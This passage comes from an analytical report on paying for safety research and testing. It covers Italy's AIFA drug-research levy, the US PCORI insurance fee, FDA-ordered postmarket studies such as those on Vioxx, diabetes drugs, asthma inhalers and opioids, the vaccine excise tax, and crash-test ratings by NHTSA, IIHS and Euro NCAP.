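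Some of these studies answered questions that a company would have preferred to leave alone. One compared two versions of factor VIII, the clotting protein that people with severe haemophilia lack. The first version came from donated blood plasma, and the second, which was far more expensive, came from genetically engineered cells. Patients can develop antibodies that stop the treatment working, and among 251 patients the rate was 87 per cent higher with the expensive version. Another trial found that a low dose of the drug rituximab helped patients with a rare complication of hepatitis C, and AIFA then decided that the health service should provide it. AIFA both funded the research and had a say in what the health service would pay for, a link that ALLHAT lacked.

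The overall record is more mixed. Traversa and colleagues classed four of the 39 published studies as possible breakthroughs and twelve as conclusive, half of which showed that a treatment did not work. The other 23 gave only early evidence that needed testing in a larger trial. The classification may be generous because it relied on each study's own conclusions. The median study had planned to enrol 60 patients, and the agency could hardly expect many definitive answers at €214,000 a project. Rare diseases also leave few patients to recruit.

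### Why the Italian money sits unspent

The published studies took a median of 74 months from contract to publication. AIFA also took until March 2016 to complete a call for proposals it had launched in 2012, and the whole programme was on hold at the time. Traversa and colleagues name scepticism about the role and quality of independent research as one of several possible reasons. More calls followed, and by 2018 the agency had supported 282 studies (De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues, *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)*, 2026). After a long gap, it issued a call in 2023 on cancer, heart disease and stroke.

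The companies kept paying throughout. AIFA's *Costi contabilizzati 2023* (2024) reports that the agency spent €3.5 million on independent research in 2022 and €4.6 million in 2023. *Costi contabilizzati 2025* (2026) reports €6.4 million for 2024 and €3.9 million for 2025. At the end of 2025 the agency held €87.8 million set aside for research calls and another €31.4 million from the 2 per cent charge, enough together for about 30 years of spending at the 2025 rate.

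Spending should now rise, because AIFA's president, Robert Nisticò, has made independent research a priority and the agency held two calls for proposals in 2025. The first offered €17.8 million for research on rare diseases and attracted 100 proposals. The second offered €20 million for trials on antibiotic resistance and precision medicine and attracted 107 (AIFA, 2025). But the delays may already have done some damage. De Paola and colleagues, who work at the agency, found that non-commercial trials were a small and shrinking part of Italy's rare-disease research between 2022 and May 2026.

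The second call also rules out some of the most useful trials, because no study can receive more than €1 million or last more than 36 months. ALLHAT cost about a hundred times that much and took eight years. AIFA has enough unspent money for one very large trial, but under its rules it must divide the money among many small ones.

Italy's experience suggests that a guaranteed income from a levy does not ensure that research gets done. The agency had the money and the legal power to spend it, but for long periods it issued no calls for proposals or was slow to complete them. A deadline for spending the money, or a separate body with no other job, might have helped more than the extra 2 per cent did.

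### The American charge on health insurance

The United States has such a separate body, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which the Affordable Care Act of 2010 created. This non-profit funds comparisons of treatments already in use. Part of its money comes from a charge on health insurers and on employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves. They report the charge once a year on a tax form, based on the average number of people they cover, according to the IRS's *10-Year extension of Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee*.

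*IRS Adjusts PCORI Fee* (2025), from IFEBP, an association for people who manage employee benefits, gives the charge as $3.84 per person for plan years ending between October 2025 and September 2026, up from $3.47 the year before. An employer covering 10,000 people pays $38,400, and the charge raises $384 million for every 100 million people covered. The rate rises each year with national health spending, without an annual vote in Congress. Unlike in Italy, the revenue does not depend on how companies classify their advertising.

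It also matters who pays. Unlike drug companies, insurers and employers pay for treatment, so they usually save money when a cheap drug turns out to work as well as an expensive one. A compulsory charge on them can therefore leave them all better off, as it did for the five AI developers in the invented example.

PCORI's board sets its research priorities. Most of the members are appointed by the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The board includes patients, doctors, and representatives of insurers and drug companies, so the industry can influence the priorities but not control them. One trial PCORI funded compared a low and a higher dose of aspirin in people with heart disease and found no significant difference in deaths, heart attacks and strokes.

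Congress limited how PCORI's findings can be used. The Act requires the institute to make them public, but forbids it to use a cost per year of healthy life as the threshold for recommending a treatment. The findings also don't dictate what insurers must cover. These limits reassured people who feared that the government would ration care, but they also mean that a finding like ALLHAT's could again have little effect on prescribing, though part of the trust fund pays the federal health department to tell doctors about the results.

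The charge also depends on Congress renewing it. It originally covered only plan years ending before October 2019, and the law extending it through 2029 was not signed until 20 December of that year. A trial as long as ALLHAT that started now would still be under way when the charge expired, so PCORI would have to begin it without knowing whether Congress would renew the money.

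## Studies and surveillance after a drug is on sale

Trials before approval miss many harms that are rare or slow to appear, so regulators, companies and researchers keep looking for them after a drug is on sale. This work, known as post-market surveillance, ranges from doctors' reports about single patients to new trials with thousands of people. In the United States, the drug's maker pays for much of this work because the FDA can order it to carry out studies.

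### How Vioxx came off the market

Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003, and about two million people were taking the drug in 2004, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. An earlier Merck trial had found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on another painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the FDA had no general power to make the company run a trial to settle the matter.

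The answer about Vioxx's safety came from a trial meant to show Merck whether the drug prevented growths in the colon, which would have given it a new use. In the trial, 2,586 patients took either Vioxx or a placebo. Over three years, 3.6 per cent of the Vioxx group had a harmful blood clot, usually causing a heart attack or stroke, against 2.0 per cent of the placebo group, as NEJM Clinician reports. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, reports no difference between the groups during the first 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, and the FDA said at the time that it had not required the withdrawal.

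A one-year trial would probably have missed the harm, and most doctors would probably have missed it too. Of every 36 Vioxx patients in the trial who had a clot, about 20 would have had one without the drug, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Sudden liver failure in a healthy person is much easier to connect with a drug, but a small increase in a common illness can hurt far more people. If two million people had taken Vioxx for three years at the trial's level of risk, about 32,000 of them would have had a clot because of it. The real figure depends on doses, how long people took the drug and how healthy they were.

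### The power Congress gave the FDA in 2007

Before 2007 the FDA could require studies after approval only in special cases, such as accelerated approval or drugs that companies had not yet tested in children. Otherwise it had to ask for a voluntary commitment. Under the 2007 law it can order a study of a prescription drug for any of three reasons, which FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011) sets out:

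- to assess a known serious risk
- to assess signs of a serious risk
- to look for an unexpected serious risk when the data suggest there could be one

The FDA can order a safety study when it approves a drug, or later if new safety information appears. The results of Merck's trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen would have been enough to justify a later order.

The FDA can order a company to study a drug only if reports of side effects and the agency's own monitoring of health records will not answer the safety question. It can order a clinical trial, in which the investigators decide who gets the drug, only if a cheaper kind of study will not answer it. The agency chooses the question and can specify the design and the patients. The company pays for the work and usually chooses who does it.

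Each order comes with a timetable for submitting a final plan, completing the study and sending in the report. The company normally proposes the dates, and the FDA checks that they are realistic. A company that misses a date breaks the law unless it has "good cause". Under the draft rules in FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2023), the reason for the delay must have been directly related to the missed date, outside the company's control and not reasonably foreseeable when the timetable was set. Slow comments from the FDA on a good plan would count, but a company's delay in launching the drug generally would not.

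The fine is up to $250,000 per violation, with a limit of $1 million per proceeding. If the company does not comply after a warning, the fine doubles every 30 days, up to a total of $10 million, or about a day and a half of Vioxx's sales in 2003. The FDA can also treat the drug as illegally labelled or bar its sale. Either would cost the company far more, but would also take the drug away from patients who need it.

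### How many studies finish on time

Companies had 1,636 required studies open at the end of September 2024, the date of the latest annual figures. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counts 70 per cent of them as on schedule, but more than half of that 70 per cent had not started. A study that nobody has begun counts as on schedule until its planned start date passes.

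Following the studies ordered in a single year is more informative. The FDA ordered 316 in fiscal year 2018, and their status six years after that year ended was as follows.

| Status in September 2024 | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finished and accepted by the FDA | 112 | 35% |
| Report submitted, FDA still to decide | 19 | 6% |
| Under way and on schedule | 33 | 10% |
| Not started, but not yet due to start | 13 | 4% |
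| Behind schedule | 75 | 24% |
| Cancelled by the FDA | 64 | 20% |

The FDA cancels a study when it is no longer feasible or useful, or when the company withdraws the drug. Some of those 64 cancellations were probably sensible, but even in those cases the planned study did not provide an answer to the original question.

These figures include studies ordered under older laws. Of the open safety studies that the FDA ordered under the 2007 power, 25 per cent were behind schedule or abandoned, compared with 41 per cent of the required studies in children. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* found that companies completed fewer than a quarter of required children's studies by the original due date, and fewer than 60 per cent within ten years of approval.

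Independent reviewers and the FDA have disagreed about how to measure progress on postapproval studies. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) found that 54 per cent of studies dating from 2009 and 2010 were complete after five to six years. The FDA replied that 88 per cent of required studies were on schedule, and that the analysis had mixed required studies with voluntary ones, according to *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017). A doctor waiting for results would care more about the first figure, because it measures how many studies were finished rather than how many were on schedule.

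Maximilian Siebert and colleagues found a more favourable figure, which Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. Companies had completed 76 of 88 required or promised trials by the end of 2023, but those trials involved only 59 of the 370 drugs in the sample. In an earlier period, more than half of newly approved drugs had at least one required study, so the 88 trials are probably a small part of what the FDA asked for. Companies published the results of 94 per cent of the completed efficacy trials but only 75 per cent of the safety trials.

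The finished studies are often useful. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Is Issuing More Postmarketing Requirements, but Challenges with Oversight Persist* (2016) examined the 108 studies that the FDA accepted as complete in 2014. The FDA required action after 58 of them, including 32 changes to the safety information on a drug's label. The 2007 law has not clearly made the whole system faster. AJMC reports that a study of 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019 found no significant change in the time to a drug's first safety action.

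### Why companies are late

Some delays are nobody's fault. The company and the FDA may disagree about a study's design, or patients may not want to join a trial of a drug their doctor can already prescribe. One company told the FDA that "enrollment is challenging and is behind schedule", according to the HHS Office of Inspector General.

A company whose drug is on sale has little reason to hurry the studies that regulators require after approval. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* concludes that companies appear to have little to lose once a drug is approved, and that regulators in Europe and the United States rarely use their powers to enforce these studies.

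The FDA told Mezher in 2017 that it had never fined a company for failing to carry out a required study. The inspector general found that the agency had sent only one warning letter about the studies ordered from 2008 to 2014, after seven written messages over almost two years. The agency's computer system could not alert staff when a progress report was overdue, so some staff kept their own lists. Raising the maximum fine would probably achieve little while the FDA does not impose fines.

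### Heart trials for diabetes drugs

The FDA's most expensive demand was for evidence that new drugs for type 2 diabetes were safe for the heart. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of the diabetes drug Avandia and found 43 per cent higher odds of a heart attack among patients taking it. Diabetes already raises the risk of heart disease, so a drug that lowered blood sugar but damaged the heart might do more harm than good. From December 2008, the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80 per cent increase in heart risk before approval. If those results did not also rule out a 30 per cent increase, it asked the makers to do so after approval.

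Going from 80 to 30 per cent makes a trial much larger. If *M* is the risk ratio the trial has to rule out, and the two groups are equal in size, the number of heart attacks, strokes and heart-related deaths it needs to observe is roughly

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln *M*)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, and 1.28 to a 90 per cent chance that a harmless drug passes. The trial needs about 120 events for *M* = 1.8 and about 610 for *M* = 1.3. If 2 per cent of patients have an event each year, reaching 610 events means following about 10,000 patients for three years. The $347 million heart-failure trial in the earlier study of pivotal trials also followed thousands of patients to count deaths and hospital admissions, so it gives a rough idea of the cost.

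The trials that the companies paid for mostly found that their drugs did not cause heart attacks, though they revealed other harms. In a trial of 16,492 patients, 3.5 per cent of those on saxagliptin went into hospital with heart failure, against 2.8 per cent on a placebo. In 2015, a trial of empagliflozin by its makers in 7,020 patients with both diabetes and heart disease unexpectedly found that the drug reduced deaths from heart disease and stroke. These killed 3.7 per cent of patients on the drug, against 5.9 per cent on a placebo. Doctors now also prescribe drugs of this type for heart failure in people without diabetes. The companies might have run such a trial eventually anyway, but probably not so soon, since the drug was meant to lower blood sugar.

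By then the original reason for the rule looked weaker. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on Avandia after a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the extra heart attacks. Outside advisers voted 10 to 9 in 2018 to keep the rule, but the FDA withdrew it in 2020, noting that none of the trials had found the increase in heart attacks or strokes it had feared. It proposed instead that companies collect at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a new drug, including in older patients and those with heart or kidney disease. At an event rate of 2 per cent a year, 4,000 patient-years would produce about 80 events among patients on the drug. Even with an equally large comparison group, that is far too few to rule out a 30 per cent increase in risk.

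The case for relaxing the rule is that, after a dozen reassuring trials, the next is less likely to find a problem, and the cost may discourage companies from developing diabetes drugs. The case against is that nobody predicted the benefits either, so a calculation based only on expected harms would have undervalued the trials from the start.

### Asthma inhalers and a common design

Each maker of a diabetes drug designed its own trial, which made the drugs hard to compare. For asthma inhalers, the FDA got several companies to use nearly the same trial design.

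The inhalers contained long-acting beta-agonists, drugs that keep the airways open for about twelve hours. A trial of one of them, salmeterol, enrolled more than 26,000 patients. Thirteen patients on the drug died of asthma, compared with 3 on the placebo. Doctors suspected that the danger disappeared if patients also took an inhaled steroid, but deaths were too rare for an ordinary trial to test this.

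In 2011 the FDA ordered AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and Novartis each to run a trial in adults and teenagers, and GlaxoSmithKline to run another in children. Patients in the adult trials took either a steroid alone or a steroid with the long-acting drug for 26 weeks. The companies counted the same serious events: hospital admissions, intubations (insertion of a breathing tube) and deaths due to asthma. A joint committee of outside experts judged which events were due to asthma, so no company could judge its own events more leniently than the others did.

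Three of the four adult trials enrolled about 11,700 patients each. Novartis stopped the fourth early when it withdrew its product from the American market. Each large trial had to rule out a doubling of the risk. The four trials covered 36,010 patients in total, and serious events occurred in 0.66 per cent of those on the combination and 0.60 per cent of those on the steroid alone. The pooled data ruled out an increase in risk of more than 43 per cent, and patients on the combination had fewer asthma attacks. In December 2017 the FDA removed its most prominent warning from the combination inhalers.

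Even this did not settle the question about deaths, because only two people died of asthma, both in the combination group, and that is too few to conclude much from. The trials also excluded people with a history of life-threatening asthma, who may be at the greatest risk. A single company might have made the same choice, but because all four followed a common design, none of the trials provided evidence on these patients.

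### Opioid makers and twelve years of waiting

In 2013 the FDA ordered the makers of long-acting opioid painkillers to study how often patients became addicted, overdosed or died, and whether long-term use could make pain worse. The companies formed a consortium to share the work and the cost. In 2016 the FDA replaced its original requirements with eleven studies, ten of them observational and one a clinical trial.

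The FDA's outside advisers did not consider the two main observational studies until May 2025. Among patients starting long-term opioid treatment, about 22 per cent began to misuse the drugs within a year, meaning they did not take them as prescribed. About 9 per cent abused them, for example to get high, and between 1 and 6 per cent became addicted, depending on the group of patients and the measure. In July 2025 the FDA ordered changes to opioid labels to describe these risks.

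Twelve years is a long time to wait for a warning during an overdose epidemic. The results are also limited, because the addiction study had no comparison group without opioids. It measured how often problems arose, but could not show how many of these patients would have had a problem with another treatment, or whether the pain relief was worth the risk.

The proposed clinical trial would give everyone an opioid first, then randomly assign only those who did well on it to continue or taper off. Critics objected that many of the patients harmed by the drug would be removed before the comparison began. Patients who tapered off might also have withdrawal symptoms that looked like returning pain, making the opioid seem more effective. In 2025 the FDA was still calling on the companies to complete a controlled trial of long-term use.

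### What companies gain and lose by working together

The asthma programme shows that when every company counts the same events in the same way, they can combine their data to answer a question that none could answer alone. This is the main benefit of a common design. Sharing one study can also save money, since the companies do not each have to build a network of hospitals or prepare the same health records. If the regulator orders every company to take part, then, as with a levy, none can leave the others to pay.

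Joint studies also reduce the competitive risk of a bad result. If one opioid maker had found on its own that its drug was unusually addictive, it might have lost sales to its rivals. A finding about all long-acting opioids does less to favour one company over another. This should make each company less afraid of the study, but all of them also have the same reason to delay it, and no rival would benefit from finishing first.

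The asthma companies had something to gain because a good result could remove a warning that hurt sales. Diabetes companies could hope for a new claim about the heart. The opioid makers could expect little except more warnings. Three programmes are too few to prove that these incentives explain the difference in speed, and addiction is harder to study than asthma attacks. Still, a regulator that orders a joint study the companies could not profit from should expect to have to enforce the deadlines, and should probably have someone outside the industry run it.

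### Searching health records

Insurance claims and hospital records can answer some questions without a new study by the company. The 2007 law required the FDA to build a system for searching these records, which became Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but arrange them in a common format. A coordinating centre sends each of them the same program to run, and they usually send back summary results without names. The FDA can then compare how often stomach bleeding occurs in people taking two different drugs, for example, without collecting everyone's medical history in one place.

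The FDA pays for Sentinel with money from Congress and user fees. In 2019 it announced contracts worth up to $220 million over five years. That is less than the heart-failure trial cost, and Sentinel can examine many drugs. The FDA also chooses what to study and can publish the results without the drug maker's agreement.

Studies of drugs already on sale can mislead because doctors do not prescribe drugs at random. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. An early analysis with Sentinel's pilot system found less stomach and bowel bleeding, one of the main risks, on dabigatran than on warfarin, an older drug. But that analysis did not fully adjust for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients matched patients more closely and instead found about 28 per cent more such bleeding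 on dabigatran, along with fewer strokes.

Insurance claims also tend to leave out details such as smoking, medicines bought without a prescription and the exact cause of death. People change insurers, which makes it hard to track harms that develop slowly. Sentinel might have helped detect the heart attacks caused by Vioxx, since heart attacks usually produce a hospital bill, but only if enough patients stayed with one insurer beyond the first 18 months of treatment.

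### The tax on vaccines

In 1986 the US Congress protected vaccine makers from most lawsuits over injuries so that they would keep producing vaccines. This protection also weakens one of the incentives to study rare injuries. A federal programme compensates injured people instead, using an excise tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it protects against. A combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine therefore carries a tax of $2.25.

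The tax has raised more than the programme has paid out, and the fund now holds over $4 billion. In *Funding Postauthorization Vaccine-Safety Science* (2024), Salmon, Orenstein, Stanley Plotkin and Robert Chen, who all had long careers in vaccines or vaccine safety, proposed spending some of the surplus on research. They argue that the public now wants health authorities to prevent rare reactions, not only detect and count them. Prevention requires finding out why a vaccine harms one person and not another, which may take years of laboratory work.

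The FDA's power to order studies does not fill this gap well, because the agency says it would not generally require routine vaccine surveillance where the data suggest no serious risk. The money involved would be modest. One per cent of a $4 billion fund is $40 million a year, about twice what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was spending on vaccine-safety monitoring when the proposal appeared. The Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Establishing Ongoing Funding for Post-Authorization Vaccine Safety Science* (2024) explains that Congress would first have to change the tax law, because the surplus is reserved for compensation.

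Congress did not make the change in the following year. Opponents of vaccines presented the proposal as an admission that nobody had studied vaccine safety after approval. According to Voices for Vaccines, Salmon replied that this misrepresented the article and that available vaccines are highly safe for the vast majority of people. In July 2025 Kennedy, the health secretary, promised to overhaul the compensation programme. If the programme begins to pay many more claims, the surplus that Salmon and colleagues hoped to use could shrink.

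## Crash tests paid for by governments and insurers

An American carmaker can sell a new model without government approval by certifying for itself that the car meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later tests a sample of cars to check. The standards are legal minimums, so they don't help a buyer tell which of two lawful cars is safer. Three programmes try to show this by crashing cars and publishing scores: the US government's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP).

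| | US NCAP | IIHS | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, and carmakers for tests they run themselves | Motor insurers, and carmakers for tests they run themselves | Governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups, insurers and carmakers |
| Who chooses the car | NHTSA | IIHS | The member or carmaker that sponsors the test |
| Who chooses the test | NHTSA, after public comment | IIHS | Euro NCAP |
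| Where the car comes from | NHTSA buys it | IIHS buys it from a dealer | A dealer or, before launch, the production line |
| Who publishes the score | NHTSA | IIHS | Euro NCAP |

### What the tests cost

The American programme's budget was $7.8 million in 2024 and $6.5 million in 2025, and NHTSA asked Congress for $5.8 million for 2026 (NHTSA, 2025). The average new car in the United States costs about $50,000, so $5.8 million would buy about 115 cars, with no money left to test them. In the same request, NHTSA promised to test cars for pedestrian protection and four more driver-assistance technologies. Its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* gives no separate figure for the programme, but shows the agency's staff falling from 782 in 2025 to 590 in 2026.

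NHTSA makes this money go further by letting carmakers run some tests themselves. If a carmaker reports that a model's automatic braking passes, NHTSA puts a checkmark next to the model on its website. For the 2026 model year, NHTSA chose one model from each of ten brands for tests to verify such claims.

Motor insurers and their associations pay for all the work of IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance claims. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) reports that the insurers have contributed $600 million over the years. Even if all of that had come in the 30 years since the ratings began, it would average only $20 million a year, about the cost of one typical pivotal drug trial.

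IIHS's *About our tests* explains that IIHS buys the cars it crashes at its own laboratory from dealers, as any customer would. This stops a carmaker from sending a specially strengthened car. IIHS also accepts results from carmakers' own tests once it has verified the data, so it does not have to crash every model itself.

Euro NCAP relies more openly on carmakers' money. Its members sponsor tests of models they choose, and carmakers can pay to have a new model tested. A carmaker that pays influences which car Euro NCAP tests and when, but Euro NCAP still sets the test and publishes the score. In January 2026 it reorganised its ratings around four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, protection in a crash, and post-crash safety, such as how easily rescuers can get people out.

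### How a score creates a market for safety

A crash rating gives each car its own score, which solves Shavell's problem of buyers who know only the average risk. The tester picks a type of crash that kills many people, then fixes the speed, the barrier and the dummies so that differences in the results come from the cars. Buyers, car magazines and companies with large fleets can use the published scores to compare models, and a carmaker with a poor score has to decide whether to improve the car.

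Suppose a carmaker sells 200,000 of a model each year at a profit of $3,000 each (these figures are invented). A poor rating puts off 3 per cent of buyers, which costs the carmaker $18 million a year, or $90 million over the five years before the next full redesign. Strengthening the car would cost $40 million for new tooling and $20 a car for extra steel, or $60 million over the same five years, so the carmaker strengthens it. If the rating put off only 1 per cent of buyers, the carmaker would lose $30 million and would not strengthen the car.

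The pressure grows as rivals improve, because a poor score stands out more. Euro NCAP's first results, in 1997, gave the Rover 100 one star out of four. Sales fell sharply and Rover dropped the model by the end of the year, though it was already an old design. Carmakers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but Volvo's S40 did so within months.

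Once nearly every car earns the top score, a rating no longer gives manufacturers a reason to improve. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* calls the American rating "a mere participation trophy" because nearly all manufacturers get four or five stars. IIHS dropped its roof-strength test in 2022 after virtually every car had earned the top rating. It has also replaced its original side test and one of its frontal tests with tougher versions.

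### The small-overlap test

IIHS's first frontal test, in 1995, simulated two similar cars meeting head-on at 40 miles an hour, with 40 per cent of their widths overlapping. Carmakers learned to do well in it, but people were still dying in frontal crashes in cars with good ratings. After investigating these crashes, IIHS introduced a test in 2012 with an overlap of only 25 per cent, like hitting a tree or a pole with the front corner. A crash like this can miss the car's main energy-absorbing beams and push the front wheel back towards the driver's feet.

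The first eleven cars tested were luxury and near-luxury models. Only two were rated good and one acceptable. The other eight, including a BMW, a Mercedes and an Audi, were rated marginal or poor. Carmakers responded by extending bumper beams and strengthening the frame around the door. By 2016, IIHS had counted 97 models whose structure had changed since the test began, and nearly three-quarters of them then earned a good rating.

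IIHS had been running the test only on the driver's side. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating there too. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor. On some models, the carmaker had visibly strengthened only the driver's side, which buyers could not have known from the rating.

IIHS added an official passenger-side test in 2017, and ten of the first thirteen midsize cars earned a good rating. IIHS could close the gap this quickly because it chose what to test and did not need the carmakers' consent, as it might have if they had been paying. But an outside tester that publishes what it will measure should expect companies to improve only that, so it also needs enough money to keep checking what they have left out.

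### Whether better-rated cars save lives

In 2005 Charles Farmer of IIHS compared drivers in crashes between two vehicles of the same type, one rated good in the original frontal test and the other rated poor. Because both drivers were in the same collision, careful drivers having milder crashes could not easily explain a difference in deaths. Schumacher and colleagues report that in head-on crashes the odds of dying were 74 per cent lower for the driver of the good car (95 per cent confidence interval 28 to 91 per cent). For all crashes between such pairs the reduction was 34 per cent, but the interval ran from a 22 per cent increase to a 65 per cent reduction. The evidence is therefore strong for head-on crashes, which resemble the test, but inconclusive for all crashes combined.

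In a 2011 study of side crashes, Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund found that, compared with drivers of cars rated poor, the risk of death was 49 per cent lower in cars rated marginal, 64 per cent lower in those rated acceptable and 70 per cent lower in those rated good. One would expect this steady improvement if the test measures something real. For the small-overlap test, Teoh and Monfort found in 2023 that drivers of cars rated good were only 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

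These studies adjusted for differences such as the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's weight and type, but they could not adjust for everything. Safety-minded people may choose well-rated cars and also drive more slowly or wear seat belts more often. A newer design may have better brakes as well as a stronger frame. All three studies were also carried out by staff of IIHS, which has an interest in showing that its ratings work.

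Schumacher and colleagues, who also work at IIHS, went further and estimated how many lives the ratings had saved. Let *F* be the number of deaths in a given year, *E* the reduction in the death rate in cars rated good compared with all other rated cars, *G*₀ the share of cars rated good when the test began, and *G* the share now. The number of lives saved that year is

*F* × *E* × (*G* − *G*₀) / (1 − *E* × *G*)

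Suppose 1,000 people died, a good rating halves the death rate, and the share of good cars has risen from 20 to 90 per cent. The formula gives 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.55, or about 636 lives saved. Adding up the estimates for the five original tests from 1999 to 2024 gives a total of 48,352 lives saved.

| Test | Introduced | Reduction in death rate, belted | Reduction in death rate, unbelted | Estimated lives saved |
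|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frontal test | 1995 | 19% | 44% | 24,920 |
| Side | 2003 | 47% | 58% | 18,224 |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 19% | 36% | 1,432 |
| Small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | 20% | 25% | 3,592 |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | 2017 | 3% | 16% | 185 |

The calculation separates people who wore seat belts from those who did not, because belt use was lower in the worse-rated cars. It does not adjust for age, sex or vehicle weight. It leaves out cars without airbags or electronic stability control, to avoid crediting the ratings with the effects of the spread of those features. In some cases, it leaves out such cars only from the model years when regulation was approaching.

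The total depends most on what carmakers would have done without IIHS. The formula assumes that the share of good cars would have stayed where it was when each test began, for up to 25 years. That seems unlikely, given the government's own tests, new legal standards and competition from carmakers that also sell in Europe. If half of the improvement would have happened anyway, the estimate falls by half, to about 24,000 lives. But the estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out people whose belt use the police did not record and improvements to unrated cars.

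Schumacher and colleagues value the lives saved at $538 billion and divide this by the insurers' $600 million to get a return of nearly 900 to 1. This ratio overstates the return to society because it leaves out what carmakers spent on making cars stronger, which buyers ultimately paid for. With about 15 million new cars and light trucks sold each year, the benefit is roughly $1,400 per vehicle, so on these figures the programme was worthwhile if the improvements cost less than that. The ratio does show that a small amount of testing can lead to much more spending on safety if the results are public.

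### Delays to the American ratings

In late 2024 NHTSA announced that, starting with 2026 models, its ratings would also cover pedestrian protection, blind-spot warning, blind-spot intervention, lane-keeping assistance and automatic braking for pedestrians. The change was to be the first major upgrade since the 2011 models. In April 2025 the carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked for a delay of at least a year.

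The association argued, with good reason, that carmakers could not know what they had to pass because NHTSA had not yet published its procedures for the pedestrian tests. It also argued that carmakers needed more time to redesign their cars. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed the changes to 2027 models but let carmakers claim credit early for the new driver-assistance features. The agency did not accept that most cars should be able to pass from the start, since the programme exists to show which ones go beyond the minimum.

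The first pedestrian safety test results came out on 18 September 2026, and 102 models from ten manufacturers passed, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*. Each car's page shows a pass, a fail, a pending result, or no result because the carmaker did not submit one. Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that carmakers with bad results will tend not to submit them.

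Pedestrian protection is also harder to sell, because it protects people other than the car's buyer. Since 2009, Euro NCAP has included it in the overall star rating, so a car that is dangerous to pedestrians can lose a star that buyers care about. The American programme shows the pedestrian result in a separate box, which buyers can easily ignore.

In August 2026 the US agency NHTSA proposed a two-year delay to its new overall ratings and the window sticker that would display them, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026). It also proposed to drop an older rollover test and an older side airbag test. TÜV Rheinland's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Removal of Dynamic Rollover Resistance Test* reports the agency's view that both tests have achieved their original goals. PRIA adds that the airbag results were hard to reproduce and had not been shown to match injuries in real crashes.

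In November NHTSA also proposed giving carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet a minimum legal standard for automatic emergency braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The agency had expected the standard to save at least 360 lives a year. Until it takes effect, more of the pressure on carmakers will have to come from the ratings.

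Government safety ratings may do a good deal to encourage carmakers to add safety features. NHTSA reports that 6 per cent of vehicles had a forward-collision warning good enough for a checkmark in 2011, when it added the feature to its ratings, and 92 per cent did in 2023. For an early form of automatic braking, the share rose from under 5 per cent in 2017 to over 80 per cent of 2023 models. Other causes also contributed. Twenty carmakers had promised NHTSA and IIHS in 2016 that they would make automatic braking standard, and the sensors were getting cheaper.

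### Why insurers were willing to pay

Insurers funded safety tests long before they paid for crash tests. In 1893 they sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The following year he used insurers' money to open a small laboratory, later Underwriters Laboratories, to test whether electrical products would start fires. Manufacturers wanted its mark because inspectors, shops and insurers asked for it, and within about two decades manufacturers' fees covered the laboratory's costs. UL Solutions, the company that now does the commercial testing, sold shares to the public in 2024. Under this auditee-pays arrangement, a manufacturer can take its product to a competing laboratory. Published standards and repeated factory inspections limit how far a laboratory can go to please its customers, but it no longer has the independence that insurers'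 funding provided.

IIHS still depends on insurers, and the work suits them because they pay out on millions of crashes a year, so even a modest improvement in cars soon lowers their costs. Their claims records also show which models have the highest losses, and the government records every fatal crash on public roads. IIHS can use these records to identify which crashes are killing people, design a test, and check a few years later whether cars that do well in it have fewer deaths.

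The tests are also cheap and repeatable. Each one destroys a single car and produces a result the same day, and another laboratory can repeat it if the carmaker disputes the finding. Buyers have reason to care about the result because they and their families will ride in the car. If customers press carmakers to change their cars, insurers do not have to.

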